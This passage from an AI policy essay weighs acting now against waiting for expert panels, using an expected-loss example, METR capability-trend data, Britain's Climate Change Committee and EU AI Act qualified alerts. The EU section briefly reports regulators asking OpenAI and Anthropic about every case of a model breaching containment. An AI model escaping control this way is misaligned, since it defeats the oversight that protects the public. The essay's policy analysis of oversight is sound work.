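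The two-month figure hardly changes because most of it doesn't depend on the length of the delay. Even a panel that reported instantly would need a 53% chance (16/30) that the government would act on its warning. A government that is ready to act now but appoints a panel instead risks being less ready later, when attention has moved on or opponents have organised. That risk probably grows with the length of the panel, so the nine-month panel may well have a lower chance of leading to action, even though it needs a higher one.

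Several of the assumptions favor the panel. If it overlooks a real danger one time in ten, the nine-month threshold with constant losses rises from 65% to 72%, even with no false alarms. The answer is also sensitive to the starting probability of danger, so two people who agree about everything a panel does can still disagree about whether to wait for it. Someone who puts that probability at 0.5 expects to lose only 10 by acting now, and would accept a nine-month panel only if the government were 98% likely to heed a warning.

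A panel is easier to justify if the government wouldn't have acted now anyway. It should then be compared with never acting, which has an expected loss of 30, so any chance of action makes the panel worthwhile. The federal government is roughly in this position in the autumn of 2026. Only the delay that a panel adds should count against it, and California's experts added none in 2026.

Nobody knows the value of *a* for a real panel on frontier AI. Uptake rates such as the 36% that Font and colleagues found in Spain are a poor substitute because they don't measure how officials respond to a warning of serious danger.

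### How fast AI is changing

The doubling of losses every four months is an assumption, but its speed is similar to some recent measurements of AI capability. The best known comes from METR, which times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, METR's earlier chart showed this length doubling every four months. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives longer doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity.

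METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, as Newsroom America reports, but the models were weaker where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

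Statisticians have questioned what a doubling means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

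Results from real work are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents meet a stricter standard, 80% success, only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Projections from benchmarks imply tasks more than 30 times as long. METR itself reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that performance drops substantially when the whole result is judged rather than only what a program can check.

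The relevant standard depends on the harm. A company that wants AI to run its research unsupervised needs high reliability, so Naam's figures apply there. But an attacker who can try a hundred times may need only one success.

The pace of AI progress may be changing. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, while two economists cited by Naam think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. Readers can't easily tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto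 freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that the benchmark index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement.

Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't be enough to calculate the monthly loss in the example. Harm also depends on how many people use a model, what systems they connect it to, how good its safeguards are and whether defenders improve as quickly as attackers. Losses could stay flat through several doublings of capability and then jump when models overcome a particular obstacle. A government that assumes that losses double steadily would do too much while they are flat and might be unprepared for the jump.

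### Ways to limit the wait

A fixed deadline is the simplest remedy for an open-ended delay, but its effect is limited because it usually binds the panel rather than the government. The Super Intelligence Force's 120-day limit, for example, doesn't oblige the president to decide anything. A stronger version would also set a date for the government's decision.

Early advice, like the Australian committee's letter, shortens the wait for answers to the easiest questions. It suits measures that are easy to reverse. When a decision is harder to reverse, a panel that advises early can commit itself to a view it would have changed after hearing more witnesses.

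A temporary rule protects people while the panel works, but the result depends heavily on what happens when the panel finishes. In the invented example with constant losses and a nine-month panel, suppose a temporary rule prevents all loss from the danger while it lasts and costs 1 a month if there is no danger. If the rule lapses unless the government renews it, the expected loss is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 100(1 − *a*). This beats a permanent rule only if the probability that the government heeds a warning is above 74%, a higher threshold than with no temporary rule. If losses double every four months, the threshold is still 74%, but it would be 94% without a temporary rule.

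Now suppose the rule stays in force unless the government lifts it. The loss is zero if there is danger and the government keeps the rule. If there is no danger, the loss is 9 when the government lifts the rule and 20 when it doesn't. If the government lifts an unnecessary rule with probability *b*, the expected loss is 0.7 × [9*b* + 20(1 − *b*)] = 14 − 7.7*b*, so a temporary rule is better than a permanent one adopted today whenever *b* is above zero. This works only if companies can comply for a few months without paying the whole 20 at the start, which they can't do if they have to build the testing centre first.

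A default outcome is therefore worth choosing deliberately. The default for Colorado's 2024 act was that it would take effect on its start date, which put pressure on negotiators only while they believed this might happen.

Governments can also agree in advance on what evidence would make them act. Fist and colleagues propose setting thresholds for when automated AI research would pose severe risks. If a company passed one, incentives would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also propose making preparations in the meantime that are worthwhile even if the danger never appears, such as developing better ways to verify what AI developers are doing. These have option value because modest preparation now keeps a later choice open.

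The difficulty is choosing what to measure. Suppose a law took effect when AI agents could complete half of all two-to-four-hour research tasks. OpenAI's estimate for October was 46%, but the company chose the tasks and estimated their length. A legislature would need to name an independent body to decide whether agents had reached the threshold. It would also have to say what happens if the test stops working, a realistic worry since METR reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

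### Britain's Climate Change Committee

A duty to respond to a report makes it harder for a government to do nothing about it. The Climate Change Act 2008 combines such a duty with binding dates. It set up the Climate Change Committee, an independent advisory panel, and requires the government to set "carbon budgets", legal limits on Britain's emissions over five-year periods.

The minister must set each budget about 12 years before it begins, after obtaining and considering the committee's advice. The minister may choose a different level from the one the committee recommends but must then publish the reasons. The committee reports to Parliament on progress every year, normally by the end of June, and the government must reply by 15 October.

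The committee's advice has often become law quickly. In May 2019 it recommended that Britain reduce its net emissions to zero by 2050, and Parliament approved the target the next month. In December 2020 it advised a 78% cut from 1990 levels by 2035, and the government put that into law in June 2021. The act was not the only reason. In 2019 there were also large climate protests, the main parties supported the target, and Theresa May was about to leave office.

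The government has been slower to act on the targets. In July 2024 the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the emission cuts needed to meet Britain's 2030 target, even though ministers had answered its reports every year. Campaigners also used the binding budgets to challenge the government in court. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government had not adequately explained how its policies would meet the budgets and ordered it to produce a new report.

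AI policy has no standard unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide, and a regulator couldn't sensibly set limits on AI models 12 years ahead. The duty to give reasons and the annual deadline would transfer to AI more easily, but neither would survive a hostile majority in Parliament. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won the next election.

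### The European Union's qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act lets its scientific panel start a process without being asked. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons.

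The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, according to its page on the panel. Bengio is one of them. The Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of members to support an alert, which means 31 votes when every seat is filled. This guards against alarms that only a few members believe in, but it could also delay an alert in an emergency.

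After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter, once it has informed the board of national representatives. Article 90 sets no deadline and doesn't require the Commission to answer the panel, so in that respect an alert is weaker than a report from the Climate Change Committee. But the Commission needs no new law to act on an alert. It can already demand documents from a company and evaluate its model. These powers over general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

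The panel's record is short. The Commission appointed the members in June and called a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered every case in which a model had breached containment and what the companies had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes this work but mentions no qualified alert, though that doesn't prove the panel never sent one.

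An alert might have added little that autumn, since the AI Office was already investigating. An alert would matter more if the panel noticed a risk that the Commission had missed or preferred not to pursue. To make alerts harder to ignore, the EU could require a public answer within, say, 30 days, with an exception for details that would help attackers.

### Who benefits from a short deadline

Fast panels favor groups that are already prepared, a drawback the worked example leaves out. If a panel asks for evidence in October and reports in November, the people who can respond are mostly those who have already written down their position. A large AI company has lawyers, policy staff and its own test results, as do a few well-funded research groups. A trade union, a small charity or a group of hospital managers may not hear about the panel until it has finished. The panel will then choose among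 proposals from the groups that were ready, and its members are likely to be specialists those groups already know.

Giving everyone more time doesn't necessarily correct this. A large company can make better use of a year than a small charity can, because it can afford to attend every meeting. Companies benefited from the longer processes in California and Colorado, whereas Cambridge's board of residents questioned both sides in four months.

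A better reply is to change how the short period works. A government can pay for outside groups to take part and require companies to give the panel their data, so that other witnesses aren't limited to what the companies publish. A standing panel can also prepare between crises. If there is still too little time to hear from most of the people affected, the panel can limit its first report to temporary measures and take public evidence before it recommends permanent ones.

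That arrangement still gives an advantage to those who came prepared. Temporary rules tend to become the draft for permanent ones, so whoever wrote the definitions in the first month will be defending existing text. Requiring the government to justify each temporary provision again at renewal would reduce this advantage, but it would also give companies another chance to weaken provisions that were working.
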